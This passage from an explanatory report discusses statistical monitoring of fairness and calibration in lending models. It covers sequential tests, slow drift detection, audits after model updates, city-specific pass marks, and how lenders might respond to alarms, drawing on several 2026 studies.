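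*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. Many more people do so when interest rates fall, and a simple monitor would then report that the model had failed. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether they came from the loans the model had scored highly. On data from 2016 to 2025, the test's value stayed below 20 both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged. A separate monitor of the overall level passed 20 in January 2018 for both models.

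If only the level is wrong, the lender can recalibrate, but if the scores no longer pick out the right loans, it has to review the model. The test is designed to detect a fall below a set limit. Another of Xu's monitors detects any change in the link between scores and outcomes, and it raised an alarm for the unchanged model in April 2018. Xu studies calibration for all borrowers together, but a lender could run the test separately for men and women, raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 40 to keep the combined risk of a false alarm at 5%.

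Outside auditors can use sequential tests to reduce the number of queries they make. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether the gap between men and women exceeds five points, stopping once the evidence is strong enough, with a limit of 4,000 queries to the model. When the approval gap was 17 points, their audit needed 191 queries on average and was right every time. At nine points, it needed 2,349 and reached a conclusion in 15 of 20 runs. For a gap of 7.5 points in true positive rates, 16 of 20 runs were inconclusive, whereas a test using all 3,362 available records was right in all 20. Unlike Xu's test, their stopping rule has no exact limit on errors.

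Ready-made software for this kind of monitoring is limited. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), two popular open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, assess a model at a single point in time. Amazon's commercial tool recalculates fairness measures for each period and raises an alert if the confidence interval falls entirely outside an allowed range. With 500 men and 500 women a month and an allowed gap of five points, Amazon's tool could miss a steady gap of eight points for a long time, because each month's margin of error is about six points. The paper's own monitor adds up each month's excess over the allowed gap, about three points in this example, until the total is large enough to raise an alarm.

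Sequential guarantees also depend on assumptions, such as one applicant's result not affecting the next. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested detectors with these guarantees on real forecasting data. They raised alarms in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried, because the data didn't meet the assumptions. The system that the paper studied used a different detector, and the system's automatic response to alarms caused damage. The paper recommends first running a monitor on clean data and publishing how often it raises an alarm on that data. A lender could do this with records from a year in which a full audit found no problem.

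### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can work as designed and still detect a shift too slowly. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that answer only when they are confident and pass other cases to a person, as a lender might automate only clear decisions. The system must be right in at least 90% of the cases it handles. In one experiment, the researchers created a conditional shift by turning a small share of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Within 2,000 checks, their monitor detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

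Such shifts are hard to catch because detecting them takes many known outcomes. If repayment falls from 90% to 87.5%, a single one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 950 known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Priye and colleagues' monitor collected the correct answers for only 5% of cases. A lender that collected outcomes at the same rate would have to make about 19,000 decisions to get 950 outcomes.

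Correcting the system after the shift reduced its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself. For a 5% conditional shift, recalibrating on fresh data restored accuracy to 91.3% but cut coverage roughly in half, to 52%. For a 10% shift, the system could not certify any cases and passed them all to people.

They also tested a prior shift, in which requests the system wasn't built for rose to 30% of the total. Accuracy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the true proportions raised accuracy to 93.5%, with coverage of 46%. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, coverage was 69% but accuracy was 86.7%, below the target. A lender that had guaranteed the target accuracy would therefore need enough staff to handle more than half of its decisions at short notice.

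The amount of evidence needed also depends on the gap between the promised limit and the true rate. With a limit of 10% errors and a true rate of 5%, Priye and colleagues calculate that certifying one group takes 179 cases, and certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 per group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. Similarly, a lender that expects an impact ratio of 0.82 would need far fewer cases to monitor a promise of at least 0.70 than one of at least 0.80.

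### After a model update

When a lender replaces its model, it can compare the old and new models on the same applicants. Suppose the old model approves 42% of a sample of 500 women, and the new one approves the same women plus 15 more, or 45%. The margin of error on the three-point increase is about 1.5 points. If the lender tested each model on a separate sample of 500 women, the margin would be about six points, too wide to detect the increase, because the women in the two samples would also differ.

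The lender can make this comparison immediately for approval rates. Comparing error rates requires loan outcomes, which the lender doesn't have for people whom only the new model would approve.

In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) study how reliable such comparisons are. They subtract the size of the gap under the original model from its size under the updated model and average the result over several periods. In an example with US census records on employment, they compared false positive rates for Black and white people across 29 states. With the same models, predictions and records, updating reduced the gap by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but increased it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented.

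When an update helps some people and harms others, the weight given to each group can change whether the update looks like an improvement overall. Suppose a new loan model narrows the gap between men and women by four points in towns and widens it by two points in the countryside. If half the test records come from each area, the average gap in the test shrinks by one point. But if 80% of actual applicants live in the countryside, the average gap among applicants grows by 0.8 points. The weights should match the people the guarantee covers, and the lender should choose them before seeing the result.

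In the census example, the false positive rate for Black people rose under both sets of weights, so even the apparent improvement came with more errors for them. Ceross and Zhu recommend publishing each group's rates under both models, as well as the gap.

Measuring only the size of a gap, not its direction, causes a subtler error. A size can't be negative, so random noise makes a gap of zero look larger than zero. In one simulation, the old model had no gap and the new one had a gap of five points. Each period's audit had 500 relevant people in one group and 2,000 in the other. Noise inflated the old gap by about two points and the new one hardly at all, so the average estimate of the increase was three points instead of five. Averaging over ten periods made the estimate vary less but didn't remove this bias, and a standard 95% interval contained the true value in only 12% of audits.

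The method for calculating the interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and applied two standard methods to the same data. The first gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The second gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, including 13 conclusions that disparity had fallen when there was no meaningful reduction. A lender that tried both methods and published the more decisive result would therefore be more likely to claim an improvement that hadn't happened.

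### Pass marks that do not carry over

In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue against a regulator publishing the same pass mark for every city. They use a measure that compares people with similar qualifications who live in different neighbourhoods, and that rises when the person from the neighbourhood with more members of a protected group gets the worse decision.

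Even a fair system scores above zero, because chance produces some pairs like this. How far above zero depends on the city. Outcomes may cluster in some districts for legitimate reasons, such as the local job market, and the protected group may happen to live in those districts. The researchers simulated fair cities without such clustering, set a threshold that 5% of them exceeded, and applied it to simulated cities with clustering. They then repeated the audits with a threshold calculated for each city. In the table, "known" means that the auditor had the true qualifications and neighbourhood make-up, and "estimated" means that the auditor inferred them from data, as in a real audit.

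| | Borrowed threshold | Threshold set for the audited city |
|---|---|---|
| Fair systems flagged (known) | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Unfair systems flagged (known) | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Fair systems flagged (estimated) | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair systems flagged (estimated) | 27.4% | 22.4% |

Local thresholds flagged far fewer fair systems, but they also caught fewer unfair ones. The drop in detection was small with estimated information and much larger with known information, where the borrowed threshold did worst. The borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair systems even when each city had 1,600 residents instead of 800. In two of the simulated cities, it flagged a fair system that scored 0.0468 and cleared an unfair one that scored 0.0405.

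A fixed legal threshold does have advantages. Everyone knows it in advance, a court can apply it without a statistician, and a firm can't argue for a more lenient one. A local threshold requires someone to decide how much regional variation a fair system may show, and that decision can determine the verdict. In Jafta and colleagues' simulations, allowing finer regional patterns cut the share of unfair systems detected from 46.6% to 14.6%. A firm that controlled this choice could excuse almost any disparity, including those that result from past segregation. The researchers therefore want the regulator to make the choice before anyone examines the outcomes, and to standardise the procedure for setting the threshold instead of the threshold itself.

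The case against a fixed limit is stronger for some measures than for others. In every city, an impact ratio of 1.0 means that the groups compared have equal approval rates, so a law can sensibly set one limit on how far below 1.0 is acceptable. But chance alone takes some fair firms below that limit more often than others. With 100 male and 100 female applicants, a lender that gives everyone a 60% chance of approval will show an impact ratio below 0.8 for women about 3% of the time. An employer that gives everyone a 10% chance of a job will do so about 29% of the time. A regulator could keep the four-fifths threshold for both and require a margin of error calculated from each firm's own numbers. That wouldn't work for the neighbourhood measure, because a perfectly fair system scores differently in each city.

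Audit results close to a pass mark can easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the five-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the 43 verdicts clearly on one side of the limit changed. An audit rule should therefore allow an "inconclusive" result and specify what a firm must do after receiving it.

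### Acting on an alarm

Some events, such as a new model, a new city or an advertising campaign aimed at different people, should trigger a new audit without any statistical test. Otherwise, the lender could commit to an audit when its running score reaches 20, or when repayment records show a gap larger than the limit it promised.

The first step after an alarm is to find out whether the rule, the records or the applicants changed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a hospital model that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients was a true case. In February 2021 this suddenly fell to one in 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the figure was still one in 22.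 Retraining the model on the assumption that it had deteriorated would have addressed the wrong problem.

Deciding how to respond to a measured gap also takes more than knowing its size. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for choosing between four responses: fix the system, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the margin of error, the number of people in the affected group and the costs of acting or waiting. For example, a gap of eight points might justify an immediate correction if it was measured on 5,000 people per group, but only more data collection if it was measured on 60. In simulations, the rule reduced the total cost of wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. That figure depends on the costs the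 researchers assigned to false alarms and missed bias, and a real lender would have to set its own.

People who apply during an audit still need decisions. Davis, Walsh and Matheny wrote that hospitals had no guidance on when to pause an unfair tool or how to manage without it. If the alarm followed an update, a lender could return to the previous model, provided that model's last audit covered the current applicants. It could also keep approving people automatically and have staff review every refusal in the affected group. This limits the harm from wrongful refusals but not from loans that people can't repay. If the lender pauses the software altogether, loan officers make the decisions, and the lender should record and test their approval rates in the same way.
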